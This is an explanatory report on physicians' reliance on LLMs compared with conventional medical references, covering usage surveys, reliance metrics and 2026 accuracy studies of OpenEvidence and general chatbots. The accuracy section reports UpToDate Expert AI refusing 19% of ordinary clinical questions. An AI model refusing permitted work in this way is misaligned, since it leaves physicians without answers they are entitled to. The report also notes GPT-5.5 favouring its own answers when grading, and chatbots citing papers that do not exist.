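# Physicians' reliance on large language models compared with conventional medical references

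## Which sources do physicians consult, and how does each produce an answer?

Physicians regularly face questions about a patient that they cannot answer from memory, such as which drug to give or at what dose. They used to ask a colleague or open a textbook, and later turned to online references and literature databases. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also asked a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to questions. Because a wrong answer from any source can harm a patient, and a right one does not help if the physician ignores it, researchers have been trying to determine whether physicians rely on LLMs too much or too little, and whether they relied on older sources any differently.

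Much depends on how a source makes its answer, because that determines what the physician can check and what the physician has to supply.

### One question, five sources

A physician might need to choose an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, for a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and can cause a stroke. The dose has to be high enough to protect her from a stroke but low enough to limit the risk of bleeding. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 25 millilitres a minute, roughly a quarter of a healthy adult's. Warfarin, the older drug, requires regular blood tests. Among the newer drugs, the kidneys remove most of a dose of dabigatran but only about a quarter of a dose of apixaban, so her poor kidney function raises dabigatran levels far more than apixaban levels.

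Her physician could open a textbook or a page in UpToDate, an online reference for clinicians. Named physicians write each UpToDate page, and editors and reviewers go over it before and after publication. The page covers a class of patients, and every subscriber who opens it on the same day reads the same text. The physician has to apply it to this woman by finding the right page and the right line of dosing advice, then noticing anything about her that the page leaves out, such as that she also takes an antifungal drug that raises apixaban levels.

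PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical papers, returns a list of records ranked by a program, with abstracts written by researchers. The physician has to work out the answer by choosing among the papers, reading them and judging whether the patients in the trials resembled this patient. Most did not, because the large trials of the newer anticoagulants excluded people with severe kidney disease like hers. A Google search adds guidelines, hospital leaflets and drug company pages. Google ranks results partly by the searcher's location, so two physicians may see different lists.

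A rule-based alert appears without the physician asking for it. It comes from a clinical decision support system, software that gives advice or warnings about a particular patient. Before LLMs, these systems mostly followed fixed rules. For example, a hospital might write a rule that shows a warning if someone orders dabigatran and the patient's latest clearance is below 30. The program takes the clearance from the woman's record, so the warning is specific to her, but it reflects only the factors in the rule. Any colleague who placed the same order for her would see the same warning. The physician decides whether to override it, and also has to remember that the absence of a warning is little assurance that the drug is safe for her. No warning appears if nobody has measured her kidney function lately or if the hospital never wrote a rule for the drug.

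With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the physician types in a case and gets a reply about that case. The model generates the reply piece by piece, using patterns from its training to select a likely continuation of the question and the text so far. The reply can account for the patient's age, clearance and antifungal together, provided the physician typed them in. Two users seldom read the same text, because the selection is partly random and physicians phrase cases differently. No author or editor has vouched for the reply, so the physician has to spot a wrong dose unaided or look the dose up elsewhere.

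A retrieval-augmented generation system turns the physician's question into a query, searches a collection of documents, and gives the best-matching passages to an LLM along with the question. The LLM then writes an answer that cites those passages and reads like a short review article about one patient. The search may miss the decisive trial, or the LLM may misstate a passage. But the physician can open the references, which a plain chatbot may not supply.

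OpenEvidence is the best-known tool of this type in American medicine. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe it as a search aid that accepts plain-language questions and case details. Its chief executive calls it a search engine and says that every answer comes with sources. eMarketer reports that it draws on 35 million peer-reviewed items and that, according to the company, it does not answer when it finds no concrete evidence. Since July 2026 the tool has also graded the papers it cites. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, an A means rigorous systematic reviews and a D can mean animal data. The company does not disclose the tool's architecture or underlying LLM, so the general two-stage method described above can only approximate how it works.

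OpenEvidence can give two users different answers about the same patient. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* lists a feature from April 2026 that lets clinicians save templates that change how the tool responds. Answers also seem to vary with location. For *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standardised searches on ten common conditions and named their institution and location in each query. They rated the answers to US-based searches as better aligned with guidelines (p = 0.02). This finding is tentative because a small group rated its own searches. But such a difference could be decisive for the woman with poor kidneys, because the American label allows a reduced dose of dabigatran at her clearance, while the European label rules the drug out.

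### Where the categories run together

Products now straddle these five types. UpToDate has added Expert AI, an LLM-based tool, so a physician who "looked it up in UpToDate" may have read an edited page or a generated answer. Google places AI Overviews, summaries that an LLM writes, above its list of links. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin included those summaries when they compared clinical AI tools with general chatbots in June 2026, because clinicians routinely come across them, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports. (The general chatbots scored highest, a result that both OpenEvidence and UpToDate dispute.)

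LLMs are also moving into the electronic patient record, where alerts appear. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, announced in March 2026 that it would add OpenEvidence to its patient record system, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). Tools sold under different names may also work in similar ways. Doximity, an online network for US physicians, asked members to compare its own chatbot with rival tools on questions of their choosing. In 67% of 1,315 comparisons, they called the answer they preferred "nearly the same" as the other or a "bit better". Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) attributes this to the tools' comparable underlying language models. Because Doximity was testing its own product, the results are weak evidence of which answer was better, but the company had less reason to exaggerate how similar the answers were.

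AI features in conventional references complicate research. A trial that gives one group an LLM and the other group "the usual resources" now compares LLM text with human text only if someone has switched those features off.

### Who pays for the answer

UpToDate sells subscriptions to hospitals and individual physicians. The US government funds PubMed. Google earns its money from advertising, and the companies behind the general chatbots offer free and paid versions. OpenEvidence is free for physicians. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) cites an NBC News interview in which OpenEvidence's chief executive said that physicians register with their national provider number and can then ask as many questions as they like.

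Advertisers pay for OpenEvidence instead. MedCity News (2026) reports that it sells advertising space to pharmaceutical companies and medical device makers. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts expected advertising income for 2026 at $400–500 million. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated annualised revenue at $300 million in July, twice the level of the previous December.

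The anticoagulant question shows why this arrangement makes people uneasy. Warfarin is an old generic that companies have little reason to promote, whereas the newer drugs have made their manufacturers a lot of money. Prasad, in *Which AI will Medical Doctors Use?*, a physician's commentary, warns that advertisers may want to play down the shortcomings of a treatment, which doctors want to know. He says much the same of medical journals and conferences, so on his view the literature that the older references summarise is not free of the problem either. Nothing in these accounts shows that an advertisement has changed an OpenEvidence answer. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a critical commentary, acknowledges that nobody claims advertising picks the treatments, but warns that a tool's source of income sooner or later shapes its priorities.

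Publishers have a stake as well. OpenEvidence has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA. In November 2026, the American College of Physicians (ACP) and OpenEvidence announced that the company would license ACP's guidance and the articles in its journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine* (ACP and OpenEvidence, 2026). The French-language post *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out that the JAMA Network published the largest study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence while licensing content to the company.

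### Reliance, trust and automation bias

*Reliance* is a physician's behaviour in adopting, adapting or rejecting a source's advice. It differs from *trust*, which is how the physician feels about the source. A young doctor on a night shift may distrust chatbots and still copy a dose from one because there is nobody to ask, while a senior colleague may think highly of the same chatbot and never use it. A questionnaire can measure trust, but researchers have to record physicians' decisions to measure reliance.

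*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not raise it. In the first form, a chatbot suggests the standard dose of dabigatran for the woman with a clearance of 25, and the physician prescribes it. In the second, the physician orders the drug, sees no warning because her record holds no recent kidney test, and assumes the order is safe. An LLM can also cause the second form, even though it issues no alerts. A fluent page on stroke risk that leaves out the antifungal drug makes it easier for the physician to forget it.

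*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice when the physician could have done better without it. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or not using correct advice when the physician is wrong. For example, a physician has under-relied if they prescribe the standard dose out of habit, dismiss a chatbot's correct objection, and the patient bleeds as a result.

### How many physicians use these tools

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% use AI in their practices. In the full results, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question named at least one use. The 81% also includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered.

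Even the 72% figure overstates how many physicians use AI to look things up, because it also counts its use for billing codes, visit notes and translation. The closest category to looking something up is "summaries of medical research and standards of care", which 39% of the physicians surveyed had adopted in their practice, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%. All of these figures are self-reported, and the AMA cautions that changes to the questionnaire limit strict comparison between years.

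The other widely quoted figures come from companies with a commercial interest. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of members surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used AI in their practice, up from 47% the previous spring, and that 35% used it to search the literature. Its 74% figure for daily use covers only AI users, so a little under half of all respondents in that wave used AI daily. Doximity says the results may not generalise to other physicians.

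OpenEvidence states on its website that 65% of US physicians use the platform, and OpenEvidence (2026) claimed in a March press release that "the majority of all practicing physicians" use it daily. These claims are hard to check independently, but they can be compared with data the company gave to researchers. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis of about 271 million OpenEvidence questions in JAMA in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives the totals as 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, over the thirty months to June 2026. The company had told NBC News that about 650,000 US doctors used the platform in April 2026 alone. That number may have included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or the researchers may have counted more strictly. If 650,000 doctors make up 65% of the profession, a majority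 is more than 500,000, so nearly every physician in the JAMA data would have to use the tool every day. The daily claim therefore looks inflated, but wide monthly use seems plausible, since active users of all professions reached 703,265 in June 2026.

The JAMA study is more informative on what physicians ask, though three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, so the anticoagulant question is more typical of real use than the diagnostic puzzle. Clinicians with fewer than ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Many questions were outside the physician's own specialty, including about 70% of those from surgeons and 73% of those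 from anaesthesiologists.

None of these counts measures how often physicians used other resources. A July 2026 press release from OpenEvidence (2026) gives some evidence from one arm of a randomised study, in which board-certified physicians worked through clinical cases with any resource they liked. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other external chatbots together in 19.8%. The company presents this as a victory over its rivals, but by these figures the physicians consulted no external chatbot in well over half of their responses.

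### When physicians ask an LLM, and how they check it

Some physicians use different tools for different tasks. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching and research centre, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general-purpose model for a second opinion on tricky cases (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

Many other physicians use an LLM in addition to the older sources. In *Academic Orthopaedic Surgeons Prefer Peer-Reviewed Guidelines Over Artificial Intelligence and Social Media*, Bhatia, Romoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed the orthopaedic surgeons of one Californian academic department and got sixteen replies. Fifteen surgeons had used peer-reviewed guidelines for patient care, five had used an LLM and two had used social media. All five LLM users said it was helpful, and all five also used guidelines. Seven of the sixteen had used an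 LLM for their own medical care. With so few respondents, the true share using LLMs for patient care could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. The surgeons also reported only whether they had *ever* used a source, so rewriting a single discharge letter with an LLM counts the same as using one daily to help with diagnosis.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed seventeen doctors training as general practitioners in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a German medical reference, followed by Google's AI summaries. They used their own devices and mostly did not pay for the tools. Fourteen described the LLM as a source of ideas, typically further possible diagnoses in an unclear case. Nine used it to confirm a judgement they had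 already formed, and one explained that in hospital you ring the senior physician, but in a practice you are alone. Several still preferred to ask a colleague when a case was truly uncertain.

Fourteen of the seventeen trainees said that the decision stayed with them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Seven thought that plausible, polished answers encourage uncritical acceptance, and three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them or come close to it. Twelve had encountered invented or contradictory content, often references to papers that do not exist. The seventeen were volunteers from the 48 trainees the researchers approached, and they were reporting from memory. People can also be influenced without noticing, so three is better read as a minimum.

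Twelve of the doctors checked the LLM's answer against a guideline or another reference they trusted, so they still use conventional sources as the standard. Only six said they opened the sources the LLM cited. American doctors seem to do much the same. Most of those NBC News interviewed about OpenEvidence follow its links only when a result surprises them, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Doctors who check this way catch answers that contradict what they already believe, but miss wrong answers that agree with a mistaken belief.

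Nine of the German trainees said they relied on their own medical knowledge to catch mistakes, and one remarked that noticing a mistake takes some knowledge in the first place. A cardiologist would probably question a full dose of dabigatran for the woman with failing kidneys, but a surgeon who asks because anticoagulants are not his field is less likely to notice the error.

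## How is reliance measured, and when is it too much or too little?

To tell whether a physician has over-relied on a chatbot, researchers need to know what the physician would have done without its advice. Suppose a surgeon follows a chatbot's advice and prescribes a full dose of dabigatran, which is unsafe for his patient because her kidneys are failing. He has over-relied on the chatbot if he would have chosen a safe treatment on his own. If he would have prescribed the full dose anyway, the prescription is the same, but the chatbot only confirmed his mistake.

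### Why a score does not show reliance

The most common measure in this research is accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 16 of which measured accuracy.

Accuracy does not show how people used the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine a program that answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. Someone who accepts all ten answers, including the three wrong ones, scores 70%. Someone who rejects all three wrong answers but also rejects three of the right ones gets the same score.

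Adding a group without advice shows whether the advice helped on average, but the same gain can come from people accepting less of the advice or more of it. In another of their invented examples, people accept half of the program's advice and score 50%. One kind of explanation raises the score to 60% by leading them to accept only 30% of the advice but choose better which advice to accept. Another kind also raises it to 60%, but by leading them to accept 90%.

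Most researchers therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise the answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way.

### Two fractions

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this sequence into two fractions. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often a physician accepts a correction:

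RAIR = cases where the physician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the physician was first wrong and the AI right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often a physician resists a wrong suggestion:

RSR = cases where the physician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the physician was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR rises when a surgeon gives up the full dose after a chatbot correctly objects, and RSR rises when a surgeon keeps a safe dose despite a chatbot's wrong advice. If RAIR is 60%, the physician under-relied on the AI in the other 40% of cases where the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right. If RSR is 65%, the other 35% were harmful reversals, in which the physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. Both fractions leave out cases where the physician and the AI agreed from the start, because reliance can't be inferred from them, as *Biased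 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. A physician who keeps a shared answer could be relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

Neither fraction means much without the other. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Someone who follows a random 30% of the advice has a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two add up to 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so a total well above 100% suggests that the person can.

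This check casts doubt on one conclusion from Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they may simply have disliked switching. When the program also highlighted the words its advice was based on, RAIR rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and RSR barely changed, which is better evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

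The fractions can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

Combining the two kinds of case into one score hides such changes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that when the AI explained its advice, an overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

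### From reliance to accuracy

RAIR and RSR determine how much a source helps once it is clear how often the physician and the source are each right:

accuracy with advice = accuracy alone + (share of cases with physician wrong and source right × RAIR) − (share with physician right and source wrong × (1 − RSR))

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the physician alone would be right in 700 and the AI in 850. The physician's RAIR is 60% and RSR is 65%.

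| Before the advice | Cases | Right after the advice | Right if the physician always follows the AI | Right if the physician always picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Only the AI right | 250 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| Only the physician right | 100 | 65 | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 815 | 850 | 950 |

The advice leads physicians to correct 150 wrong answers and change 35 correct ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81.5%. Always following the AI would give 85%, and following it only when it is right would give 95%.

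If the physician then becomes more deferential, with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 40%, accuracy rises again, to 84%, but harmful reversals increase from 35 to 60. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would record an improvement. The AI alone is right in 250 cases and the physician alone in 100, so each percentage point gained in RAIR offsets a loss of 2.5 points in RSR.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how the errors affect patients. A missed correction leaves the patient with the treatment she would have received anyway, while a harmful reversal gives the wrong treatment to a patient whose physician had first chosen the right one. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an error caused by AI advice and one the person would have made alone. The formula gives both errors equal weight and ignores severity, so a fatal overdose counts the same as an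 unnecessary blood test.

The formula also assumes that physicians change an answer only when they disagree with the source, and then only to the source's answer. Real physicians come close to this. For the dermatology study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the formula gives an accuracy of 83.4%. The actual accuracy was 82.6%, because physicians abandoned six correct answers that the AI had also given. Some people change their answers on a second look regardless of the advice, so a careful experiment would include a group that reconsiders without advice.

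### Too much by what standard?

The physician in the example scores 81.5%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would do alone. This suggests she should follow the AI more, but 35 of her errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, blame this contradiction on the usual definition, under which people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Physicians do not know whether the advice is right when they decide, so following a source that is usually right can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person. Reliance is too high or too low when this probability is above or below that of an ideal decision-maker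 with the same information.

Setting aside the 50 cases where both are wrong, the physician in the example follows the AI in 185 of 350 disagreements, or 53%. If the details of each case were enough to show who was right, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 250 of them, or 71%. By this standard, the physician relies on the AI too little, despite her harmful reversals.

The method also separates two reasons why she falls short of 95%. If she still followed the AI 185 times but always chose cases where it was right, she would score 88.5%. She loses 6.5 points by following it too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and another 7 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. Telling physicians how accurate a source is could reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss may require helping them judge individual answers.

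Under this standard, a physician who had no way to tell from a case whether she or this AI was right should follow it every time, even though that would mean accepting all 100 harmful reversals. She could then never over-rely on it, however many right answers she gave up. RAIR and RSR count those reversals whether or not the decision was reasonable at the time, so they are more useful for judging harm than for judging the physician.

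### What the before-and-after method misses

Physicians often consult a source before they have an answer. A surgeon who opens OpenEvidence because he doesn't know which anticoagulant to give has no initial answer to revise. Asking him for one first may change his behaviour, because people tend to stick to an initial guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. If so, experiments that require an initial answer would show less switching and make physicians look more resistant to advice, good or bad, than they are in practice.

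Both fractions also leave out shared mistakes, even though a chatbot that confirms a wrong dose may stop the surgeon from ringing a colleague. An older way of scoring, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every shared mistake as over-reliance, although the surgeon might have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Neither fraction captures mistakes that physicians make because no warning appeared.

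RSR is often calculated from few cases, because good sources are seldom wrong when the physician is right. A physician who answered 20 questions like those in the example would meet about two such cases. Researchers can get round this by including extra wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' program was 86% accurate on hotel reviews, but they selected reviews so that it was right on only half. The resulting scores are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with the same program in ordinary use.

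Reliance on conventional references is harder to measure this way. An UpToDate page does not recommend a dose for a particular patient, so a researcher must decide what the page advised for that patient before judging whether the physician relied on it. LLM answers raise a similar problem when they offer three possible diagnoses or give the right drug but the wrong dose.

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had lay participants, so the typical RAIR and RSR values in this literature may not apply to physicians.

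### Other measures, and what each one confuses

**Weight of advice** suits questions with a numerical answer, such as a patient's risk of cancer. It measures how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A doctor first gives a patient a 60% chance of surviving two weeks, then reads an estimate of 90% and changes hers to 72%. She has moved 12 of the 30 percentage points toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it in full.

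Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, used this measure with 283 palliative care clinicians, who each estimated two-week survival for five patients described in writing. Everyone received the same advice from an algorithm, but the researchers told half of them that it came from another clinician. Clinicians gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when told it came from a colleague. The researchers had described the algorithm as only as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so the label alone seems to have made the difference.

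Weight of advice does not show whether people were right to change their estimates, since a move towards a wrong estimate counts the same as a move towards a right one. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) explain in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* that the benchmark of 0.5, below which researchers often conclude that people undervalue advice, assumes the adviser comes from the same population as the person advised. A much better adviser deserves more weight than that. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may come from doctors who all move halfway or from a group in which half ignore the advice and half copy it. In Pálfi and colleagues' experiment, British general practitioners (GPs) on average gave a cancer-risk algorithm about the same weight as their own judgement.

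**Agreement rate** is the share of all final decisions that match the source's advice. It does not distinguish reliance from already having the same opinion. In the 1,000 cases above, a physician who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with them at least 600 times.

The *switch fraction* avoids this by measuring how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the two initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for it. But the measure doesn't account for who was right. The physician above switched in 185 cases. Depending on which cases those were, her accuracy could be as high as 88.5% or as low as 68.5%, which is slightly worse than with no advice.

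**Override rate**, a familiar measure for drug alerts, is the share of recommendations or warnings that physicians reject. A high rate could mean that physicians dismiss good warnings or that the system produces too many useless ones. If 70% of a system's recommendations are known to be right and physicians override 40%, they must have rejected some good ones, but the rate does not show how many or whether they also accepted bad ones.

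**The score gap between groups given right and wrong advice** comes from experiments that randomly assign physicians to one or the other. It combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Physicians who would score 70% alone, with a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 65%, would score 88% if all the advice were right and 45.5% if all of it were wrong. Of that 42.5-point gap, 18 points come from accepted corrections and 24.5 from harmful reversals. Researchers can separate the two only if they add a group without advice or record each physician's answer before giving advice. The gap also does not measure a source's effect in practice, where right and wrong answers are mixed.

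In **trust questionnaires**, people report how they feel about a source or how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance followed the AI more often, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although RAIR differed by nine percentage points.

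Physicians' accounts of their own behavior can also mislead. Pálfi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer-risk algorithm when it contradicted them. But when Pálfi's team tested other GPs, the algorithm's influence did not fall substantially in such cases.

**Clicks on sources** are easy for a company to record, but they don't reliably show whether physicians check what they read. A physician who does not click may trust the answer blindly, know the paper already, or be short of time. She may also check the answer in a separate reference, as most of the trainees in Dreher and colleagues' interviews did, which a click counter inside the chatbot would not record. Citations can influence people who never open them, because readers often treat their presence as proof, as *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes. A click shows that the physician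 opened the paper, but not that she read the relevant passage or would have changed the dose if it had contradicted the answer.

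## How accurate are LLMs and conventional references on clinical questions?

Three large comparisons from the summer of 2026 tried to measure how accurately LLMs answer clinical questions, with conflicting results. General chatbots beat the tools built for physicians in the first comparison and lost to them in the other two. None tested an edited UpToDate page or a textbook, so they measure the accuracy of conventional references only indirectly, through the scores of physicians who used those references.

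### A win for the general chatbots

The first comparison is the NYU Langone and University of Texas study mentioned earlier, published in *Nature Medicine* in June. The researchers tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection with marking criteria written by physicians. A panel of three AI models marked the answers. After the journal's reviewers raised concerns about these two tests, the team added a third test of 100 questions that NYU Langone doctors had typed into the hospital's GPT system during their daily work. This test also included Google's AI Overview. Twelve US physicians marked the answers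 from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians marked each answer. The scores below come from Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a report for the German technology site heise.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
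| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA result is the weakest evidence of the three. Claude answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. Unlike a patient, an exam question also supplies every relevant fact and includes the right answer among the options. Spichak also reports the reviewers' concern that the general models had already been trained on the benchmark questions and their answers.

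The doctors' own questions are more informative, and two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, told Spichak they found this part the most compelling. The general models also did better on most individual questions, according to TechTarget, so a few very bad answers do not explain the gap. But the gap between Claude and OpenEvidence was less than a third of a mark, and the physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. In written comments, the graders most often criticised OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview for incomplete content and omissions that could affect safety. Ghassemi suggested that overall impressions favour general models because they write more fluently.

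UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The refusals could explain why it ranked last. If the graders gave every refusal the lowest mark, its actual answers would average about 3.7, about the same as Gemini's. A refusal is a much smaller problem than a wrong dose stated confidently, because the physician loses a minute and looks elsewhere.

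Both companies criticized the study. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it, citing "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal and his institution required. The team recommends that hospitals develop their own LLMs, so it may have had some interest in the result. But that would not explain why physicians who could not see the systems' names gave OpenEvidence lower marks.

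UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous standard for a right answer. The researchers published their marking scheme and some sample questions but not the full set. The criticism about the standard is fair, because an average of 3.5 shows that physicians liked an answer but not that the answer was right.

### A win for OpenEvidence

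A few weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite ranking in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their benchmark, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Many were short and factual, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, or whether a common antifungal is safe in pregnancy.

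A total of 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In each comparison, a physician saw a question from their own specialty with two anonymous answers side by side, and chose which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The general-purpose models could search the web.

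The main result is each system's *win difference*, the percentage of its comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four scales.

Graders judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the rest. If only answers rated "much better" count as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy falls to 9.6 points. Length also affected the ratings, because graders tended to prefer the longer answer and GPT-5.5's was usually shorter. But OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one.

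Some evidence suggests that graders were rating their general impression of an answer. Two-thirds of them saw no reference lists, yet in this group OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, at 38.8 points. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which may account for part of that lead. Graders took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five scales, which left little time to look anything up. Graders who saw the same pair of answers agreed only modestly. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 100% when two people always agree, was between 23% and 38% on four of the scales and 9% on ease of checking.

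### Why the rankings differ

Feng and colleagues suggest that the source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Their questions came from OpenEvidence users, while the NYU questions came from users of a hospital GPT system. Physicians who use both may use them for different purposes, as Rodman does when he looks up doses in one and discusses difficult cases with the other. If so, each study tested the type of tool that performed better on the kind of question its users usually ask it.

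But the difference in questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, AI models marked the HealthBench answers, and the general models won by at least 14 points. When Feng and colleagues gave specialists 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence still won, though its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

The graders are a more likely cause. Feng and colleagues had LLMs repeat the specialists' comparisons, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Even when the verdicts of three LLMs were combined, their ranking of the systems had almost no correlation with the specialists' ranking (−0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the LLMs mostly agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, so bias among AI graders does not easily explain the NYU result. The NYU graders also applied fixed criteria, which leaves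 less room for personal preference.

NYU had twelve physicians score answers one at a time, and it is not known whether they were matched to questions by specialty. A cardiologist grading an answer about skin infections may reward clear writing because she cannot judge the treatment. Specialists in the relevant field are more likely to notice a wrong drug, and graders can spot omissions more easily when they see two answers together.

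The two teams may also have tested different versions of OpenEvidence. The company doesn't number its releases, so outsiders can't tell how much the tool changed between the studies. Feng and colleagues used a direct software link to the tool, partly because answers copied from the website can lose their formatting or get cut short. The NYU team's answers may have had these problems if the team had to copy them from the website, as OpenEvidence's account of turning the team down suggests.

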